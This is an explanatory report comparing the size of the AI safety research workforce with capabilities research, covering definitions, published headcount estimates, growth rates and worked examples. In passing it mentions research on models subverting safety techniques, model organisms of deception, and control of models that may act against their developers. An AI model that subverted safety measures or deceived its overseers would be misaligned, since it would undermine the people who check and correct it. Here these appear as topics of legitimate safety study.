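# The size of the AI safety research workforce compared with capabilities researchers

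## What is being compared, and why people compare it

AI safety research is meant to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause serious harm. Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things faster or at lower cost. Both draw on machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and the same companies often pay for both. A few hundred to a few thousand people work on AI safety, depending on who is counted, and far more people work on capabilities.

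Describing that difference means answering three questions: how large each group is, how far apart they are in pay and professional standing, and whether safety research is short mainly of suitable people or of money to employ them. The last question matters most in practice, because a donor would fund training if the shortage were of people and salaries if it were of money.

### Frontier companies and their researchers

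A frontier company is one that trains the most capable AI models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the usual examples, but the group has no clear boundary. One rough criterion is whether a company has a frontier safety policy, which is a protocol for testing models for severe risks and limiting them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that had published one, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Sixteen companies had promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. A workforce count that covers three companies will differ from one that covers twenty, even if both are accurate.

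The main product of these companies is the large language model, and making one takes several stages. In pre-training, thousands of specialised chips gradually adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well across an enormous collection of documents. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions, write software and refuse some harmful requests. Staff test the model, release it, keep it running and sell access to it.

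Much of the work outside AI companies' safety teams is not research. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found that sales and related roles grew within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job postings, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI cautions that postings show whom a company hopes to hire and are weak evidence of who already works there. Still, with shares that large, it would be a mistake to count everyone outside the safety teams as a capabilities researcher.

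An undated job advertisement for capabilities researchers, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, gives "comparing compute efficiency of different Transformer variants" as a sample project. The Transformer is the neural network design behind most language models, and compute efficiency is how capable a model the design produces for a given amount of computing. An engineer on this project might make a small change to the way the model relates one word to another, train several small models with and without the change using equal amounts of computing, and compare how well they predict text they have not seen before. If the altered design reaches the same accuracy with, say, a tenth less computing, the engineer repeats the test on larger models, because gains at small scale can vanish at large scale. If the gain survives, the company's next model will be cheaper to train, or more capable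 at the same price.

Other capabilities jobs are closer to operations. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* advertises a role on the team that trains the company's production models, for people who want to split their time about equally between research and engineering. Team members run experiments to shorten each training step, trace faults through hardware and networks, and answer alerts during launches, sometimes on evenings and weekends. People disagree about whether someone who spends a launch week tracing a network fault counts as a "researcher", as they do about many other cases.

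Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* gives examples of safety work. Alignment research is the part of safety research concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. One project in the advertisement is to test AI debate with reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. In a typical version, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do, and the copy that persuades the judge earns the reward. Researchers hope that false arguments are easier to expose than to defend, so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do. In a given week the researcher might write a script that produces test questions, run the debates, measure how often the judge reaches the right answer with and without a debate, and draft figures for a paper. Another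 listed project is to train models to subvert the company's own safety techniques, to find out how well the techniques withstand this.

Alignment is only one branch of AI safety research. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Evaluation researchers build tests for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, and others design safeguards, such as systems that detect attempts at misuse.

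Day to day, people in both jobs write code, train models and study graphs, and at Anthropic both job titles include "Research Engineer". The jobs differ in the purpose of the experiments, but even the pre-training advertisement mentions a project to visualise the inside of models, which is close to interpretability, and welcomes applicants who want to align models with human values. A count based on job titles alone would therefore mix the two groups.

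### Where safety researchers work

Safety researchers have four main kinds of employer, besides a few start-ups. Frontier companies run their own safety teams, which have the advantage of direct access to unreleased models and to research compute, the computing power a company uses for research and development rather than for serving customers. Non-profits include METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to stop a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. Universities with safety groups include Berkeley, MIT and Cambridge, and members of these groups often divide their time between safety and other subjects. Governments also employ safety researchers, most visibly at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests the companies' models.

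These employers overlap. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. By November, as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators on those terms. Such an evaluator works inside one organisation while another pays their salary, so a careless count will include the same person twice.

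All the jobs described so far are technical. Non-technical safety work is policy, governance, advocacy and strategy work on AI risk. The frontier safety policies involve both kinds of work. A technical researcher builds and runs a test of whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack. A non-technical colleague works out which result should block a release, who in the company has the authority to block it, and what the law ought to require. Both contribute to safety, but it makes sense to count them separately, because including lawyers and campaigners on the safety side and only engineers on the capabilities side makes the technical safety field look larger than it is.

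### Headcount, full-time equivalents and the published range

A headcount is a number of people, while a full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time. Five professors who each give one day a week to alignment add five to a headcount but one to an FTE total. The choice of unit probably matters more for safety research, which has many part-time academics, than for capabilities research inside companies. The headcount ratio is the number of capabilities researchers divided by the number of safety researchers. It is meaningful only if both numbers use the same unit and the definitions are stated.

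FTE is the better measure of effort but is harder to obtain, because few organisations publish how their staff divide their time. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours had this difficulty when it estimated the number of people working to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. In the methods note of *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, it calls FTE the ideal unit but warns of many ambiguities over what counts as working on the problem.

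Hilton (2023) estimated in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* that about 400 people worldwide were doing this work, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. More recent estimates of the whole field, including policy staff, exceed 1,000. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on safety at the companies alone might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, gives Olson's count as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

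That percentage implies about 28 other employees for each safety worker. Those employees include salespeople, accountants and recruiters, so 28 to 1 is not the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers.

### Why the relative speed matters

The main reason to compare the two groups is that some safety problems may have to be solved before AI systems reach a certain level of capability, because a failure beyond that level could not be reversed. One example would be how to keep control of a system that outperforms its supervisors at nearly everything. If so, whether safety research solves these problems before AI systems reach that level matters much more than how fast it moves in absolute terms.

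A made-up case shows the arithmetic. If the remaining safety work would take five years at the present speed, and the dangerous level of capability is two years away, then safety research has to go two and a half times as fast, or capabilities research has to slow down by the same factor, or some mixture of the two has to happen. More generally, write *S* for the safety work still to do and *s* for the speed at which researchers do it, and write *C* and *c* for the distance to the dangerous level and the speed of approach. Safety research finishes in time if

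*S* / *s* < *C* / *c*, which is the same as *s* / *c* > *S* / *C*.

Headcounts are evidence about relative speed, the left side of the second inequality, but not about the relative size of the two tasks, the right side. A ratio of thirty capabilities researchers to one safety researcher could be harmless if the safety task is small, and even two to one could be far too high if the safety task is enormous.

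Much of the public argument is about how much safety work is left, which has no accepted measure. Amodei wants companies to slow capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He argues that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if spent on alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) agrees that capabilities are moving too fast but thinks Amodei's estimate is far too optimistic. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI.

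In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger is well placed to know, and the admission is unflattering to his employer, so it is some evidence that a lot of work remains, but it doesn't show how many people that work would need.

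Some safety research cannot start until capable models exist to study, so safety and capabilities researchers are also not two independent teams in a race. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little for this reason, and likens alignment research on the models of that time to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. If he is right, a large safety workforce in 2023 would have achieved less than the same workforce today, though theoretical work and training could still have gone ahead. The race comparison also leaves out the spread of safety methods between companies. Amodei expects companies to adopt safety techniques that a competitor has published, whereas they have commercial reasons to keep capabilities advances secret and so may repeat one another's work. One safety researcher whose method everyone adopts could then offset several capabilities researchers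 who duplicate each other's work. Both points suggest that equal numbers would be the wrong target, though they do not show what the target should be.

People also make the comparison to decide what to do with their careers or donations. Hilton gave the figure of 400 as a measure of neglectedness, meaning how little effort a problem receives. Other things equal, one more person adds more to a field of 400 than to a field of 40,000, because the most promising projects in the larger field already have someone working on them. Partly for this reason, 80,000 Hours says in *AI safety technical research* that such research could be among the highest-impact careers it has identified. An extra person doesn't always add more to a smaller field, for example when it has too few experienced people to supervise newcomers.

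Headcount gets so much attention because it is the easiest research input to observe. Researchers put their names on papers and team pages, while companies mostly keep their research budgets and allocation of computing power private. But headcount doesn't measure how much the research achieves. Ten people with little computing power may learn less than three with plenty, and a hundred people pursuing a mistaken approach may solve nothing. Headcount also leaves out AI agents, which now do some of the work in both safety and capabilities research.

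## Deciding who counts on each side

Two careful people could count the same organisations in the same week and get safety totals that differ several-fold, because each must first decide how to sort people into the two groups, how to treat part-time work, and which harms and occupations to include. Each decision can change the headcount ratio, and a few change both headcounts.

### Employer, title, topic or purpose

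The quickest method is to sort people by employer, which means listing the organisations that work on safety and adding up the names on their staff pages. Anyone can check the result. This works for a non-profit that does only safety work, though it also counts support staff such as accountants. It works badly for a frontier company, because the whole company has to go on one side. Treating all of Anthropic as a safety organisation would add pre-training engineers and salespeople to the safety total, while treating all of it as a capabilities company would leave out its alignment team. The method can also miss safety researchers at universities, because a large computer science department with one safety professor would not be listed as a safety organisation.

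Job titles help separate researchers from sales and legal staff, but they don't show whether a research engineer works on safety or capabilities. Counting only people whose titles contain "safety" or "alignment" gives a low safety total, which changes whenever a company renames a team.

Someone sorting people by research topic makes a list of subjects and checks each person's papers or projects against it. Two people using the same list should reach nearly the same total. But the total depends heavily on the length of the list, and people who publish nothing are easy to miss.

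Classifying researchers by the intended effect of their work comes closest to what most people mean by safety research. But outsiders can't observe intentions, and plenty of capabilities researchers would sincerely say they want AI to go well, so taking people at their word can greatly increase the safety total. Good intentions also don't guarantee a good effect. *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* (Cameron D., 2026) argues that safety-minded people could speed up AI progress by discussing how AI might become more capable. Cameron D. used to believe that capabilities researchers had already thought of anything such people might say, but now disagrees, partly because these questions have so many interlocking parts and plausible lines of thought that an outsider could hit on something the specialists missed. If researchers were counted by actual effect instead,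 a safety-minded person who spent a year on such analyses might count as a capabilities researcher.

### Hours, harms and occupations

Counting only full-time people undercounts the safety workforce because it leaves out many academics, while counting everyone who does any safety work overcounts it. Counting the fraction of time each person spends on safety avoids both errors when the data are available, but it doesn't help with work that serves both sides. An engineer whose experiment makes a model both more honest and more useful has no separate safety hours to report, so counting that engineer as half safety and half capabilities is an arbitrary convention.

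This overlap can matter for policy as well as for counting researchers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that splits its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Among the rules Gan tested that keep these shares constant, committing to the shares before anyone knows what the safety technology will be makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless safety work also advances capabilities.

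The count also depends on which harms are included. Hilton's figure of about 400 covered only existential risk. Including everyone who works on harm from AI would make the count much larger, because it would add people who study biased hiring software, leaks of private data and faults in driverless cars. One argument for the narrower count is that the worry about the relative speed of safety and capabilities research concerns failures that nobody could reverse. But the same technique often works against both kinds of harm. A method that stops a chatbot from helping a fraudster may also stop it from helping someone build a weapon.

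Some positions fall in between. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers only extreme misuse by people outside governments, particularly through cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It still includes five kinds of safeguard: filtering the training data, further training, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. A count based on all five would probably include people on data, product and security teams whom a count of alignment researchers would leave out.

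Including engineers, managers and operations staff raises the totals on both sides, but it changes the ratio only if one side has more of them per researcher. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 capabilities researchers work with 300 engineers, and 10 safety researchers work with 10 engineers. The ratio is 10 to 1 for researchers alone and 20 to 1 with engineers included. Engineers belong in a count meant to measure the effort each side receives, because much of the work in a modern experiment is engineering. Counting researchers alone may be a better measure of how many people choose the experiments. Either way, the same rule has to apply to both sides.

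### Three published attempts to draw the line

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted research by topic. They wanted to know what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were already researching, so that other funders could avoid paying for the same work. After reading existing research agendas and consulting experts, they settled on eleven categories of "safe AI development", which they define as developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents.

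Some of the categories concern how developers build a model, including better use of human feedback, unlearning (deliberately making a model worse at dangerous tasks) and safety by design, for instance with formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways. Others concern finding out what a model is like, through interpretability, safety evaluations and "model organisms", which are small, deliberate demonstrations of deception or other bad behaviour on which researchers can test remedies. The remaining five are robustness to unusual inputs, honesty, power-seeking tendencies, risks from AI systems interacting with one another, and control of models that may not share their developers' aims.

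Delaney and colleagues assigned each paper that fitted several categories to the one that fitted best. This prevents double counting, and a headcount could assign people the same way. The scheme leaves out research on models already in use, on technical tools for governance, and on the wider settings in which AI operates. Its main weakness for comparing the two sides is that it counts all work in a safety category as safety research, no matter how much that work also improves the product. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that safety and capabilities research have no clear boundary.

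Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed judging research by its measured effects. They worried that researchers can raise a safety score simply by making the model smarter, even though a smarter model can be safer or more dangerous. They called the accompanying rise in general ability a "capabilities externality". By their standard, research shows a clear contribution to safety only if it improves safety more than ordinary progress would have.

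They recommend measuring how much a method improves a safety goal, such as resistance to inputs designed to fool the model, and then whether it also raises scores that track general ability, such as accuracy at classifying photographs. Their worked example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it learned from. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this anyway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two extra points of accuracy usually bring three extra points of anomaly detection. A method that produces exactly those two gains has made the model safer only in the way that any gain in accuracy would, whereas one that adds the three points of anomaly detection without changing accuracy has shifted the balance towards safety.

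Hendrycks and Mazeika's approach splits some popular safety goals into parts. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, honesty and calibration, which means matching confidence to how often one is right. Accuracy is a capability, so they would have safety researchers concentrate on honesty and calibration. Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can leave the rest of the field to build them.

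The two measurements are hard to use for counting people. They apply to finished methods, so a counter would have to rate each person's output after the work was done. They have no common unit, and someone still has to decide how much extra capability is acceptable for a given gain in safety. Theoretical work may produce nothing to measure. Their underlying question, whether a safety gain would have come anyway as models improved, is still useful in disputed cases.

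The most recent of the three attempts, Westover and Sheffield's *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), is meant for rules that would slow AI development by limiting the computing power companies spend on capabilities. They want a definition that meets three conditions: restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, it should still work when companies relabel projects to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how it classifies an activity. Calling everything an AI company does a capabilities activity would meet all three, but they prefer to allow exemptions because companies could then use their remaining computing power to improve safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. If the exemptions prove too hard to judge, they suggest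 removing the ones for "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". In doubtful cases, they would much rather include harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) similarly count computing as capabilities computing if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety, and they equate safety research with "non-capabilities R&D". Under that rule, a safety researcher whose methods also make models noticeably more useful would not count on the safety side.

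Over-inclusion makes sense in a rule that companies have reasons to evade, but in a headcount it raises the ratio, so anyone who adopts it should present the result as a high estimate. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little computing as negligible. That is reasonable when the aim is to limit computing, but it suits a headcount even less than over-inclusion does, because a theorist who uses almost no computing still counts as one person.

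### Hard cases

In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Delaney and colleagues say researchers first developed the technique for safety, and that it also makes models respond more helpfully. They count work on improving it as safety research, where it was the largest category in their count of papers. Hendrycks and Mazeika are warier, because users prefer smarter models and training on their preferences can amount to making the model smarter. Many cases can be classified by the purpose of the feedback. Research on supervising answers that people can't check for themselves, such as the debate experiments described earlier, is safety research, while collecting preferences so that a model writes better code for customers is capabilities research. Some teams do both in one training run, so it is more honest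 to give the ratio twice, once with those teams counted under safety and once under capabilities.

Interpretability causes less dispute, and a list of safety topics will normally include it. But tools that show what happens inside a model can also help engineers improve the next one, so a count might classify people who use them mainly for that purpose as capabilities researchers. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an undated post on a researcher's blog, points out that new model designs may require new interpretability methods, and that knowing the infrastructure of the latest models can speed up alignment work. A person may therefore have good reasons to work on both or to switch between them, so a count needs to state the date it applies to.

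A test for dangerous capabilities makes the model neither safer nor more capable, so comparing the model's safety and capability scores before and after does not help classify the work. The test's value lies in the decisions that follow, such as delaying a release. Both the 2024 taxonomy and GovAI include such evaluations in safety research for this reason. A team that measures general coding skill so that colleagues can improve it belongs with capabilities, even though its daily work is very similar.

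People who build misuse classifiers, which are programs that look for harmful requests, could be counted as researchers or as staff who run part of the product. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude writes a short safety assessment of each conversation after it responds. On one version of Claude, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The work is published research, but the method has also been finding real misuse since June 2026. The 2024 taxonomy excludes the reduction of risks from models already in use, so a strict reading might exclude this work. Larsen and Dean put the computing used by safeguard classifiers in a separate category. It seems fairest to count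 the people who invent and test such methods as safety researchers and those who review the flagged conversations as operations staff.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the assessments improve as the models do. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's reasoning, the invention counts towards safety, but not the later improvement that comes automatically with a smarter model. The pre-training team that built the smarter model therefore stays on the capabilities side.

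Some academics study why image classifiers fail on distorted pictures and never use the word "safety". They count as safety researchers by topic, since Hendrycks and Mazeika make robustness one of their four areas of safety research, along with monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, but many of them don't count by intention. Delaney and colleagues relied partly on searching paper titles for safety terms, which would miss these researchers. Including all robustness research could add many people to the safety total, so a count that does this should show them on a separate line. If the question is about catastrophic risk, it is better to include only researchers whose methods apply to the kinds of system that could cause a catastrophe.

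Some engineers build training infrastructure that both safety and capabilities researchers use. Counting them all on the capabilities side raises the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers. They can also be left out, or divided according to how much each side uses their systems. If each side's use is proportional to its number of researchers, dividing the engineers gives the same ratio as leaving them out.

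### One research staff counted three ways

This example uses invented numbers for a frontier company with a research staff of 100, which excludes salespeople and lawyers. Under the narrow definition, only research on systems that might act against their developers' intentions counts as safety, and shared and mixed work counts as capabilities. The middle definition adds work on robustness and against misuse, and leaves shared staff out of both totals. The broad definition also counts training from human feedback as safety research.

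| Role | Staff | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 28 | Capabilities | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Training for coding and reasoning | 24 | Capabilities | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Training from human feedback | 10 | Capabilities | Capabilities | Safety |
| Shared infrastructure | 16 | Capabilities | Left out | Left out |
| Managers and operations staff | 6 | Capabilities | Left out | Left out |
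| Alignment | 4 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Interpretability | 3 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Evaluations for weapons and cyberattack skills | 3 | Left out | Safety | Safety |
| Misuse classifiers | 5 | Left out | Safety | Safety |
| Robustness | 1 | Left out | Safety | Safety |
| **Capabilities total** | | 84 | 62 | 52 |
| **Safety total** | | 7 | 16 | 26 |
| **Headcount ratio** | | 12 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

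The ratio fell by a factor of six between the columns, although nobody changed jobs. Leaving out the 22 shared staff lowers it from 12 to 8.9. Then adding the nine people who work on evaluations, misuse and robustness to the safety side lowers it to 3.9. This drop is larger because those nine people more than double the safety total.

The ten people who train models from human feedback account for the rest. Moving them from capabilities to safety nearly halves the ratio, because it takes ten from the top of the fraction and adds ten to the bottom. Leaving them out would give 3.3 to 1, and splitting them evenly would give 2.7 to 1.

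The middle definition is the easiest to defend for comparing research effort, because it covers the main kinds of technical safety work without counting a team that also exists to improve the product as safety staff. Its weakness is that some members of that team may be doing real safety research. Publishing the rows as well as the ratio lets readers who disagree about those ten people move them and recalculate the ratio.

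## Counting the people who work on AI safety

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so most estimates of the field's size start from a list of organisations. Stephen McAleese compiled such lists in 2022 and September 2025, and 80,000 Hours has drawn on both.

### Adding up organisations

Analysts list every organisation known to do safety work, estimate how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each one devotes to it, and add up the estimates. To find a growth rate, they repeat the sum for earlier years and fit a curve to the totals.

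Suppose a hypothetical field consists of a non-profit with 12 staff, two of them accountants; a university group of six people who spend half their time on safety; and a company team of eight. Excluding the accountants, the total is 10 + 3 + 8 = 21 FTEs. If the total two years earlier was 14, the field has grown by half, or about 22% a year. With totals for many years, the counter fits the curve *N* = *N*₀ × (1 + *r*)^*t* to them, where *N*₀ is the starting size, *r* is the yearly growth rate, and *t* is the number of years since the start.

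In 2022 McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 100 on non-technical AI safety. He counted only work on existential risk, but included engineers and analysts as well as scientists. He trusted staff web pages most, then what employees told him, then the names on papers and forum posts, and LinkedIn's employee figures least.

Readers found mistakes in both McAleese's list and his estimates. He had at first treated people who posted on a research forum as independent researchers, but four or five of the most prominent worked at organisations already on his list. He then looked up everyone who had posted there in the previous six months or so, and estimated that about 80 people worked outside the listed organisations. They included independent researchers, academics and people on training programmes.

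Another reader argued that McAleese's early non-technical total of 93 should be about 55, a reduction of more than a third, because several policy institutes on the list had only a few people working on AI risk. McAleese removed two organisations with no full-time researchers and cut Epoch AI from ten to four. He kept ten for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, which had put out more than 20 publications that year, about half on AI governance. The reader had heard that the true number was well under ten.

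### Three estimates combined

Hilton's January 2023 figure of about 400 combines three estimates. For the first, Hilton went through AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and judged how many full-time-equivalent staff at each organisation worked directly on existential risk. The second adapted a method by Gavin Leech that assumes some fraction of academic computer science is relevant. The third adapted McAleese's 2022 list.

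| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| Leech's method | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese's list | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

Leech's method gives the widest interval for technical researchers, probably because academic computer science is so large that a small change in the fraction assumed to work on safety adds or removes hundreds of people.

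Hilton combined the three with a geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. The technical estimates give (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3), or about 312, and the governance estimates give about 107, for a total of roughly 420. An ordinary average would give about 460 because the one high estimate, 580, would raise it more. The geometric mean is suitable when an estimate is as likely to be half the true value as double it.

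To combine the intervals, Hilton assumed the uncertainty was approximately lognormal, meaning it follows a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the number instead of adding to it. The resulting interval, 200 to 1,000, therefore extends much further above the estimate of 400 than below it.

The new figure took about two days to produce and replaced an earlier 80,000 Hours estimate of 300, which took three or four hours. Hilton warns that the difference between the two figures reflects a better estimate, not growth in the field.

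Hilton also hoped that errors would roughly cancel out. That is plausible for guesses about how many people at an organisation really work on existential risk, since some will be too high and others too low. But omitting an organisation can only lower the count. One reader of McAleese's 2022 count complained that AI Watch lacked several prominent researchers and at least four organisations, including GovAI. McAleese's list can fill some of those gaps, but organisations missing from every source remain uncounted.

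The figure of 400 excludes people in complementary roles, such as operations staff. Hilton estimated their number from the ratio of staff to researchers at organisations with enough data, and got a mean of 770 with a 90% interval from 2 to 2,357. Because this interval is so wide, it is better to leave them out of a total than to add 770.

### The 2025 count and its errors

By September 2025, McAleese's list of technical AI safety organisations had 70 entries, and those still active had 620 full-time equivalents (FTEs). A separate list of 45 non-technical organisations had 489 FTEs. Another version of the same count has 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, and McAleese rounds the total to 1,100.

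More than half of the technical organisations have five FTEs or fewer, while six large ones account for about a third of the total: the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), Apart Research (40), METR (31), Google DeepMind (30) and the interpretability start-up Goodfire (29). An error in the figure for one of these six affects the total more than the omission of several small groups.

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He then estimated each organisation's staff by hand after looking at its website, team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, and he describes each final number as an intuitive guess. Any weakness of the AI tool would therefore mainly affect which organisations he found. This kind of search is likely to favour groups that describe themselves as working on AI safety and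 have a website in English.

Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. A reader asked whether one figure was for the core team and the other for hackathon volunteers, but McAleese said it was a mistake and that he would remove the duplicate. The total would fall to 610 without the smaller entry or 580 without the larger one.

The most detailed criticism came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, who estimated that the group had 18 FTEs, where McAleese had put it at 10. He also said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. The technical list has only one Chinese entry, a research group at Peking University. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30.

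The researcher objected more broadly that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out a lot of university research by people who don't call their work AI safety. McAleese agreed and said he might add a category for people who work on safety part of the time, such as someone who studies language models and divides their time between new alignment methods and ordinary performance tests. The researcher replied that some of the missing academics work on safety more or less full time but don't describe themselves as safety researchers.

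The non-technical count also includes some overcounting. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which McAleese had put at 25 FTEs, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of the most powerful AI systems. The employee expected similar problems with other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute (15 FTEs). Counting only a quarter of the FTEs at these two institutes would remove 30 from the total. McAleese replied that he had guessed a fraction for every organisation and might have guessed too high in some cases. The largest non-technical entry is the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs. Whether regulators' staff belong in the total depends on the definition used.

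The technical figure is probably too low overall, while the errors in the non-technical figure go both ways. One reader tried to estimate the technical undercount by comparing McAleese's 2022 and 2025 data. The 2025 data gave higher totals for past years, as would happen if he kept discovering groups that had existed for years. The reader suggested that if McAleese was still missing groups at the same rate, the true number was 50% to 100% higher, or roughly 930 to 1,240 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed how he estimated their size in earlier years. The new method raises past totals without showing that anyone is missing today, so the reader's correction is probably too large.

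### How fast the field has grown

McAleese's totals for technical AI safety rose from 300 in 2022 to 620 in 2025, or about 27% a year, but the curve he fitted to the years from 2010 to 2025 gives 21% a year.

Most of the organisations don't publish their past staff numbers, so McAleese assumed that each one had always been as large as it was in 2025. His count therefore gives DeepMind 30 safety FTEs from its first year, 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people then, and McAleese agreed that his figure for that year was too high. Overestimating the early years makes later growth look slower.

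A single organisation can have a large effect on the estimated growth rate. The list has 50 FTEs in 2010, with 30 at DeepMind and the rest at two older institutes. Growing from 50 to 620 in fifteen years requires an increase of 18% a year. If DeepMind had started with one safety researcher instead of 30, the 2010 total would be 21, and reaching 620 would require 25% a year. The fitted rate would also rise, but by less, because it depends on the years in between as well.

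In 2022 McAleese assumed that organisations start small and grow steadily to their present size, and he fitted a growth rate of 28%. At least part of the drop to his later rate of 21% comes from changing that assumption rather than from slower growth. The 2022 curve also predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, well below the 620 he found.

The 27% annual growth rate is also uncertain because the two counts cover different work. The 2022 definition covered existential risk, whereas the 2025 list covers misuse as well as misalignment and includes several AI security companies. Organisations that already existed in 2022 have about 400 FTEs on the 2025 list, not 300. Growth from 400 to 620 would be only about 16% a year, although that figure ignores any hiring those organisations did after 2022. The 27% could also be too low, because the 2022 total included about 80 people outside listed organisations.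 The 2025 list has no such category, though it does include some training programmes and individual academics.

A rougher estimate by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours is useful because the same person made it for two dates. Todd said in 2022 that there were about ten technical safety groups with about ten researchers each, up from about 30 researchers in total in 2017. His total is a third of McAleese's, but the growth rate is also 27% a year. Technical research therefore probably grew by between 20% and 30% a year up to 2025, doubling about every three or four years.

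One reader thought McAleese's chart was starting to level off in 2025. McAleese pointed out that more than three months of the year remained. His technical list includes 15 organisations founded in 2024 and five founded in 2025, but very new groups are also harder to find, so the flattening is weak evidence that growth has slowed.

Non-technical work seems to have grown faster, from about 100 FTEs to 489, or 70% a year. Much of that increase must come from using a broader list of organizations, given how many people at the large institutes work on other subjects. The number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, which is some separate evidence of real growth, though some of them may only have adopted a newly popular label for work they were already doing.

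### Estimating how many people the lists miss

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites the 2025 total of 1,100 but suggests that it may be an undercount because it includes only groups that brand themselves as working on AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks, though not all of them on the risk that AI systems will seek power. For comparison, it says that one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. 80,000 Hours gives no list or calculation for its estimate, so readers cannot check which groups account for the extra people.

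Other writers have since made the estimate look more exact than it is. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* put the number of people working full-time on AI safety research in 2025 at 2,000 to 3,500. An automated check of the citation in April 2026 found that the source gave only "a few thousand", without specifying that they all worked on the same risks. The range is therefore not a new count. The latest organisation-by-organisation count appears to be McAleese's, from September 2025.

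There is a way to estimate how many organisations are missing from two lists, provided that different people compiled them independently. Ecologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see what share of it has marks. If *n*₁ is the length of the first list, *n*₂ the length of the second, and *m* the number of organisations on both, the estimated size of the whole field is

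*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

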